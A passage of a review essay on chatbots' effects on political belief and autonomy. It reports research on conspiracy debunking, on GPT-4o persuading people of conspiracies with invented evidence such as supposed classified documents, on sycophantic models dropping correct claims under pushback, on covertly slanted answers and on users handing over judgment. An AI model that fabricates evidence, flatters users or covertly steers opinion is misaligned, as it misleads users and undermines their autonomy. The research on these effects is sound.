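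The same three researchers then looked for the cause. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. A model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A chatbot then argued against the theory, and the participant rated the statement again. The analysis covered only people whose first rating was at least 50. In the first experiment, with 1,290 Americans and GPT-4, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

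| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the chatbot still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so the other features may matter somewhat. "Facts" here covers several things, including specific claims, named sources and reasoned rebuttals.

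The second experiment tested GPT-5.2 with 903 people. Participants' belief in their theory fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points in a control group that discussed something unrelated. A single message tailored to the participant's theory had about 79% of the full conversation's effect.

These conversations weaken conspiracy beliefs more often than they end them. Of the people who started above the midpoint in the second experiment, 23% finished below it, and the average rating afterwards was still 66. The participants volunteered for online studies, so they may not include the most committed believers. Belief in political conspiracy theories may also be harder to change. Metaxa and Engler cite a study in which models countered false claims of election fraud with specific facts and reduced conspiratorial thinking only marginally.

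### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Believing a conspiracy theory less makes a person's views more accurate only if the theory is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested whether a chatbot could also make people's beliefs less accurate. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o was randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

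A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. OpenAI's standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so the company's safeguards made no detectable difference. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the chatbot cited supposed classified documents and laboratory tests.

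Debunking had an advantage that the averages don't show. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, while 8% moved that far toward one. The chatbot more often persuaded people that a theory might have some merit than made them firm believers.

Two remedies worked. In the first, after the chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Participants then believed the theory less than they had at the start. The second remedy, tested in the third experiment, was to tell GPT-4o to use only accurate information, which sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. But a chatbot owner who wanted to spread a false belief would use neither. The experiments show what a chatbot from 2024 could do under instruction, but not how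 often people encounter chatbots with such instructions.

### Chatbots compared with web search

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want information, and the chatbot has not been instructed to persuade them. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that British participants learned as much from chatbots as from searching the web. Both methods increased belief in true information and reduced belief in misinformation. According to Metaxa and Engler, the topics included climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, and the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral.

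This result is compatible with the high error rates auditors have found in chatbots' answers about elections. An answer with one false claim can also contain ten true ones that the reader didn't know, and people who search the web also find false information. A chatbot's mistakes matter most when what someone does depends on a single detail, such as the date of an election.

Metaxa and Engler also mention research suggesting that people gain shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web searches. This is consistent with the British result, because a test of which statements people believe doesn't measure how well they understand them. For example, a person may correctly say that a statement about carbon taxes is true but be unable to explain how the tax works or answer an objection to it.

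Comparing chatbots with search also assumes that people would otherwise have searched. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the right comparison is with whatever people would have been doing without the chatbot. Suppose that 80% of people get the right answer to a question whether they use a chatbot or a search engine. Of every 100 chatbot users, 60 would have searched, and the other 40 would have guessed and been right half the time. Without the chatbot, the number with the right answer would be

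0.8 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 68.

With the chatbot, 80 people get the right answer. That is more than without it, even though the chatbot is no better than search in this invented example. If the 40 chatbot users would otherwise have read a newspaper that was right 95% of the time, 86 people would have been right without the chatbot, so using it would have made the group less accurate.

### How far people take a chatbot's word

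Someone who treats a chatbot as an epistemic authority accepts what it says without checking the reasons. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version of this idea from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which the authority's word replaces the person's own weighing of the evidence. In the weighted average that Morrin and colleagues use for testimony, this would mean giving one's own view no weight.

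The conspiracy experiments are evidence that people do not defer completely to chatbots. A chatbot that told people their theory was false without using facts changed their beliefs less than the other chatbots did, which should not have happened if people had simply taken its word. Costello and colleagues also combined three experiments with 2,594 participants and found that trust in AI made a modest difference. Each extra point on a seven-point trust scale added about 2 points to the reduction in belief, but belief still fell by nearly 11 points among people with below-average trust. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports an experiment in which 955 people talked with a model that they believed to be either an AI or a human expert, and the label made no significant difference to the effect.

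But people did take some of what the chatbot said on trust. In the experiments where GPT-4o argued for or against conspiracy theories, it made an average of 40 claims per conversation, and few participants are likely to have looked up more than a handful. False claims changed people's beliefs about as much as accurate ones. The most likely explanation is that participants judged whether the chatbot's claims supported its conclusion, but mostly accepted the claims themselves. This kind of deference is hard to notice in oneself, because a person who follows an argument step by step has good reason to feel that they thought it through.

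People also seem to argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more easily persuaded. In pilot studies, people said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed, so they may have seen little point in trying to change its mind.

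This seems to conflict with the finding that an AI label made no difference to conspiracy beliefs. However, the human in that experiment was presented as an expert, while Tomaino's was another participant. People may defer about equally to an expert and an AI, and less to a stranger. The topics also differ, because people who believe a conspiracy theory have usually collected reasons for it, while few people have worked out their reasons for exercising in the morning.

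Single conversations can't show whether deference becomes a habit. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses "belief offloading" to mean that people hand over the forming and upholding of their beliefs to an AI, with consequences for their behaviour. A clear example would be a person who asks a chatbot what to think of each new bill, and asks again whenever a friend disagrees, whereas looking up a candidate's voting record once would hardly count.

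### Flattery and disagreement

When users do push back, the result depends partly on the chatbot. A sycophantic model may give up a correct answer to agree with the user. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models questions on subjects such as health, law, politics and history, then challenged their answers with scripted replies. Some were mild ("I don't think that's quite right") and others blunt ("That's completely false"). A Llama model classified the 32,340 responses.

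The models validated the user in 85% of responses, through praise, an apology or a show of agreement, but kept their original claim in 65%. They softened the claim in about 18% and dropped or replaced it in about 17%. They apologized in a third of responses, usually while repeating the same answer. The rate at which they abandoned a claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. These figures measure firmness rather than accuracy, and a model with a wrong answer should change it.

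Politeness can also mislead users, who may read "you're right to question that" as a concession even if the next sentence repeats the disputed claim. In advice tasks, the models referred users to an outside authority in 28% of replies to objections, and in 57% when the advice concerned health. These referrals reduce the models' own authority where a mistake could do the most harm. The study classified only replies to objections, so it doesn't show how often the models' first answers referred users to an outside authority.

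People seem to trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them. When GPT-4o argued for a theory that participants already half believed, their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 when it argued against the theory. They also rated the agreeing chatbot's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, but considered it about as unbiased as the one that disagreed. Participants said that the chatbot promoting the theory told them more that was new, so flattery can't explain all of the difference. But that chatbot also made their beliefs less accurate, so a company that trained its chatbot to maximize users' trust could be rewarding it for making their beliefs less accurate.

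Users can still trust a chatbot that disagrees with them. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which news chatbots that gave balanced accounts appealed to people of different ideologies, including strong believers in conspiracy theories.

### When the chatbot shows its reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Chat products often show users a summary of these steps, or status labels such as "evaluating". Companies present this as transparency, but Lack and colleagues argue that it may encourage misplaced deference. The steps look like human deliberation, so users can easily come to think the model can exercise judgment. If they also believe that it knows more than they do, they have a reason to let it judge for them. Studies have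 found that the displayed steps don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should discourage people from asking models to explain their outputs. They cite research in which even random explanations raised trust in an AI system. However, they report no experiment of their own on chains of thought, and they accept that showing a model's steps doesn't necessarily increase deference.

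Their advice also has a drawback. Users need reasons to believe an answer, which are different from an account of how the model reached it. A chatbot that says a tax cut would widen the deficit should show the revenue figures so that people can check them, whether or not it used them in the way it describes. An experiment could settle part of the dispute by giving people a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without visible reasoning. If the reasoning made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, it would be helping them judge. If the reasoning made them accept more of both, it would mainly be making the chatbot look authoritative.

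### The Epistemia argument

Some researchers think the problem goes beyond accuracy and deference. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation, giving people "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". Their argument starts from how a model produces text. It repeatedly selects a next word according to

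P(next word | all the words so far),

the probability of each possible word given the text up to that point. Truth doesn't appear in the formula, so on their account a true continuation and a false one are the same kind of output. Larger models become more fluent without gaining any way to tell the two apart.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also compare chatbots with search engines. A search engine returns a list of documents for users to compare, while a chatbot searches, selects and explains in one step, and returns a single confident answer. Users who find that answer plausible have no obvious reason to look further. The researchers therefore see a danger even in correct answers, because a chatbot that is usually right makes checking seem unnecessary.

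The claim about models is too strong. Truth can affect the probabilities without appearing in the formula, because people write "Paris is the capital of France" far more often than they write that Lyon is. Companies also train models with rewards for correct answers. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information did much to stop it promoting conspiracy theories, which suggests that it has some way to distinguish true claims from false ones, though the instruction may only have made it more cautious. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could correctly reply that users still can't tell when a model's probabilities match the facts, and that point is more important.

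Fluency alone also doesn't explain why chatbots persuade people. When the researchers told GPT-4 not to use facts, it was just as fluent but had only about a third of its usual effect. People wanted evidence, but they accepted invented evidence almost as readily as real evidence. A more accurate claim would be that people accept specific, relevant detail instead of checking whether it is true. This is a serious weakness, although a well-informed liar could also exploit it without AI.

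### One answer in place of many sources

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a common worry that voters who replace search engines with chatbots will get narrower or less reliable views of political issues. In *Position*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) name one ability people might lose, "source monitoring", which is psychologists' term for remembering and evaluating where a claim came from. A reader who remembers only that a chatbot gave a figure won't know to discount it if it came from a campaign's website, or to drop it if the campaign turns out to have made it up.

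Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that letting a chatbot search the web and link to its sources makes it more convincing without giving it knowledge. This underrates how useful these tools are to users, who can open a link and find that the page contradicts the answer. But few people do. Lack and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw a Google AI Overview clicked through to check the source.

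A link isn't always enough, even for those who click. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that users need to know whether a source supports the specific claim, why the system chose it, and how to challenge the answer if it proves wrong. They also want systems to signal the limits of their competence and tell users what to do about those limits. For example, when chatbots cited partisan sites before the 2026 midterms, readers could see the links, but almost no answers warned them that the sites were partisan.

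In the best available test of whether losing the list of sources makes people less accurate, chatbot users did as well as people who searched the web. The searchers may have compared sources and gained nothing from it. They may also have read only the first result or two, in which case search never supplied much of the comparison that chatbots are said to be destroying. Recording which pages people open, and for how long, would show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, chatbot users could still end up with less accurate beliefs later, if a source proves unreliable and they can't remember which of their beliefs depended on it.

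### Is the idea of truth itself changing?

People can change how they find things out without changing what they mean by "true". Someone who relies on a weather app still thinks a forecast of rain is right because it rains, not because the app predicted it. Their idea of truth would change only if they started to think a claim was true because a chatbot said it or because the chatbot's answer sounded right.

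There is little direct evidence that chatbots change what people think makes a claim true. The experiments described here measured what people believed, whom they trusted and how much they argued, but none measured this. The limited indirect evidence suggests that people's standards haven't changed. When Costello and colleagues asked people whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them, most mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People who hadn't been persuaded often complained of too little evidence. Both groups still expected claims to be supported by good evidence, even if they were poor at checking whether the evidence was good.

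A better study would randomly assign people to spend several months using a chatbot that gives one answer, a chatbot that sets out conflicting sources side by side, or ordinary web search. At the start and the end, researchers would show everyone cases in which a chatbot's answer conflicts with an original document, such as the text of a law. People who merely rely on chatbots should change their minds after reading the document. People who still believe the chatbot's answer, and can give no reason to doubt the document, may be using a different standard of truth. The test should also include claims from newspapers and friends, because a changed idea of truth would affect how people judge those too, while a habit of trusting chatbots would not. The study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two groups. It should include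 teenagers, some of whom have used chatbots for as long as they have looked things up for themselves.

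## Autonomy: when a chatbot's influence wrongs the person influenced

A chatbot could leave someone with more accurate beliefs and still wrong them. Suppose its owner secretly instructs it to persuade voters to support a tax that would benefit them. The voters end up with a sound opinion, but the owner has steered them to it without their knowledge. One explanation of why this is wrong is that it violates their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern their beliefs and choices by reasons they can examine.

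### Two accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes an autonomous person as someone who can think choices through and would, on reflection, accept the resulting motives as their own. They don't have to examine every decision, but they must be able to. Rational persuasion respects this ability because it offers reasons that the listener can weigh and reject. Manipulation, on this account, is hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers a person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them, and the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily find out.

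Susser and colleagues think manipulation does some harm even when it helps. They imagine a person whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight. The person would be glad, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. They accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, could outweigh this harm.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. A father can guilt his daughter into canceling a trip to New York by repeatedly telling her that it will make her parents "sick with fear", even if she knows exactly what he is doing. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a trick stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it. Victims would then seem partly to blame for not being alert, and governments might educate the public instead of regulating the manipulators.

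Klenk instead argues that people act manipulatively when they try to make someone do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. Klenk first called this "carelessness" but later switched to "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. Manipulation in this sense can be acceptable, as when parents distract a child who is too young to follow an argument.

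### Five kinds of chatbot influence

The two definitions give different verdicts on the kinds of influence that researchers have tested.

| Influence | Manipulation as hidden influence | Manipulation as indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Open argument for a policy | No, unless it deceives | Yes, if the operator selects arguments only for their effect |
| Arguments slipped into other conversations | Yes, if users don't notice | Not if the operator makes sure they give real reasons |
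| Autocomplete with a planted slant | Yes | Yes, if the operator wants only the change in opinion |
| Accurate summary with a planted slant | Yes | Unclear |
| Answer fitted to the user's party | Yes, if someone intends it to steer the user | Yes, if the aim is only to please |

Open argument is the hardest case for Susser and colleagues' account. If a chatbot openly argued for a policy but always sent its most persuasive draft, as some of Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots did, users could still read and reject every argument. But its operator would be choosing arguments without regard to whether they were good, and Klenk's definition explains why that seems wrong.

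Klenk's account of manipulation is harder to apply to covert argument. In the eight-week field experiment, a bookkeeper worried about automation might read that a guaranteed income would make retraining easier. That is a real reason to support the policy, so an operator who took care to supply such reasons might not count as manipulative. Yet the bookkeeper would surely want to know that a hidden instruction had prompted the remark. Hiding an argument's purpose and not caring whether the argument is good seem to be different wrongs, and an operator can commit either without the other.

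Autocomplete can involve both, since most writers in the experiments denied that the slanted suggestions had influenced them. A slanted summary is a less clear case because it may give readers plenty of real reasons for one conclusion while leaving out the reasons against it, and Klenk's definition doesn't plainly cover the omission. Readers can't easily notice what is missing, so a deliberate omission fits the hidden-influence account better. An operator might reply that every summary has to leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway car, where unavoidable bumping doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

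Tailoring an answer to a user can help them reason. For example, a voter who cares most about drug prices can use an answer that focuses on each candidate's position on them. Slanting the answer toward the voter's party because agreement keeps customers happy doesn't help the voter reason. ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly in that direction, but nobody has shown that OpenAI intended it.

Both definitions require someone to have an aim, so neither covers a slant that nobody planned, such as GPT-4o's apparent leaning in its default history summaries. Readers can't examine that slant any more easily than a deliberate one. People can therefore lose some control over their beliefs without anyone manipulating them.

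In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that people can also be manipulated without losing autonomy. They imagine an app that prompts a woman to question her goals and free herself from convention. She endorses every change she makes, yet she seems to have given too much of her life over to the app. The example is debatable because she uses the app for this very purpose, so it may not be manipulating her. Their practical conclusion is sounder. They argue that whether a technology reduces people's autonomy has to be tested and can't be settled by a definition of manipulation.

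### Comparing chatbots with public deliberation

One such test compares a chatbot's influence with that of deliberative polling, which many people consider legitimate. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023 and tested whether chatbots moved opinion in the same direction as deliberation had.

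Researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and to one of 12 topics, such as taxes, voting rules or how chatbots should behave. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic with the model, which was not instructed to persuade them. The rest talked with it about travel. About 44% of those who discussed their assigned topic said the conversation had changed their views.

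Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the chatbot conversations. Chance alone would produce a link this strong about one time in 50 for the questions on American politics, and one in 100 for those on chatbots. The travel group showed no such link, so neither answering the questions twice nor simply using a chatbot explains it. The six models had similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

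Deliberation had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the chatbot conversations left it about the same (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, because a chatbot may be less likely to disagree than a person from the other party, but they didn't test this.

The method depends on accepting deliberation as the standard. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and that old polls go out of date. A chatbot could also give people better information than the deliberators had and still score lower because it moved them in the opposite direction.

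Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural, but it measures where opinions end up. A chatbot that secretly pushed people toward the deliberators' conclusions would score very well. The benchmark can detect political bias, at least by the standard of deliberation, but not whether users were free to examine the reasons for their new views.

### Users who hand over their judgment

Sometimes a user asks the chatbot to decide without anyone steering them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer chatbot from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time. The researchers call a person "disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts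 rarely reveal someone's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for these outcomes.

A small Claude model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

- **Distorted beliefs.** In a severe case, the chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
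- **Distorted value judgments.** In a moderate case, the user regularly asks the chatbot what is right or wrong. In a severe one, the user systematically leaves moral judgments to it.
- **Distorted actions.** In a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on society and culture, but in fewer than 1% of those on software.

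These rates depend on how accurately the model classified conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. False alarms can also greatly inflate the measured rate of such rare behavior. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

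The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found that users had apparently acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In another 0.018%, users had done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it, with some saying "It wasn't me." The researchers found no such cases involving value judgments, but they could detect them only if users came to regret a judgment and told the chatbot so. Someone who had adopted a chatbot's opinion of a politician would have no reason to do that.

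A person can ask a chatbot for a verdict without losing autonomy. Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from deference, since people often have good reason to follow a doctor's or a parent's advice. Gutoreva and colleagues similarly argue that people have always used tools to do some of their thinking, and that the danger is in handing over evaluation without any practice of checking it. A voter who asks a chatbot to compare two tax plans against priorities she has chosen still governs her own choice, but this is less clear if she asks which priorities she should have.

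In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so users seem to like them. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of person who submits ratings may have changed.

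### A few companies, many users

Even if no individual user is wronged, the public as a whole may lose some control over its opinions. Susser and colleagues point out that democratic institutions exist to register people's independent decisions. Suppose a million voters ask a chatbot about high rents, and it always mentions a shortage of new homes before mentioning landlords. Each voter can examine what the chatbot says, and none has been deceived, but their votes are less independent than if they had started from different accounts.

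Morrin and colleagues warn that a few developers set the default memory, personality and agreeableness of chatbots used by very large numbers of people. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) add that a single answer hides the views it leaves out, and that those views are hard to find because rival models tend to answer alike.

Every newspaper and textbook also frames what it reports, so a complaint about chatbots' framing has to rest on how many people receive the same framing and how easily they can find another. The same concern applied to newspapers with national audiences, but anyone could read a rival's front page.

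Dissatisfied users can also switch to a different chatbot or, in some products, choose a different personality, but this helps only if they notice a problem and the alternatives differ. The six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested changed opinions in much the same way, so switching among them would have made little difference.

The most hopeful reply is that chatbots can help people reason together. Hewitt and colleagues cite an early result by Tessler and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2024, that AI can help people find common ground in democratic deliberation. Hewitt and colleagues found no such effect in their experiment, which suggests that a private conversation with a chatbot is not enough and that people may also need to hear from one another.

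### Testing the remedies

European law relies partly on disclosure. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that labeling a chatbot as an AI did not reduce persuasion, while showing people the chatbot's instructions cut it by half. This fits Susser and colleagues' argument that people need to know who is trying to influence them, how and why.

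Operators have little reason to volunteer that information, because participants who read the instructions considered the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. An operator could also publish false instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosure should be binding and open to audit. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they targeted the audience.

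AI-literacy training requires less of companies. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand showed some participants a short warning that people can instruct a chatbot to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. Everyone then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their view on housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%. Adding which side the chatbot would argue for to the warning made no detectable difference.

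The 48% is an average of percentage reductions. On a 100-point scale, people who saw no warning moved 8.42 points on average, and the average reduction was 2.06 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The averages weight the two experiments differently, so neither fraction is exact. Trust in AI did not fall detectably, but the experiments didn't test whether the warning also makes people resist accurate corrections, as the partisan warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested did.

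Orchinik and Rand gave their warning just before a conversation in which the chatbot argued with the user. Warnings did not detectably reduce the influence of biased autocomplete, which doesn't seem to argue with the user. Literacy training may therefore protect people least from the influence they are least likely to notice. Klenk's objection also applies to this training, because it makes the public responsible for defending itself and leaves the manipulator free to continue.

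There is less evidence on user control. Turning off ChatGPT's memory removes a small shift in slant, but users can't turn off slant that comes from training or a hidden system prompt. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that some people, given more control, would choose a chatbot that flatters them and makes their decisions for them.

Independent monitoring doesn't depend on users noticing anything. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue openly to persuade many people, which would make it easier to regulate. Their experiment didn't test slanted answers to political questions, though. Repeated audits can look for such answers. If the auditors could also see the system prompt, they could check whether the company had planned the slant. No experiment has tested whether such monitoring changes what companies do, but repeated audits can reveal a slant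 that the company doesn't know about and so can't disclose.
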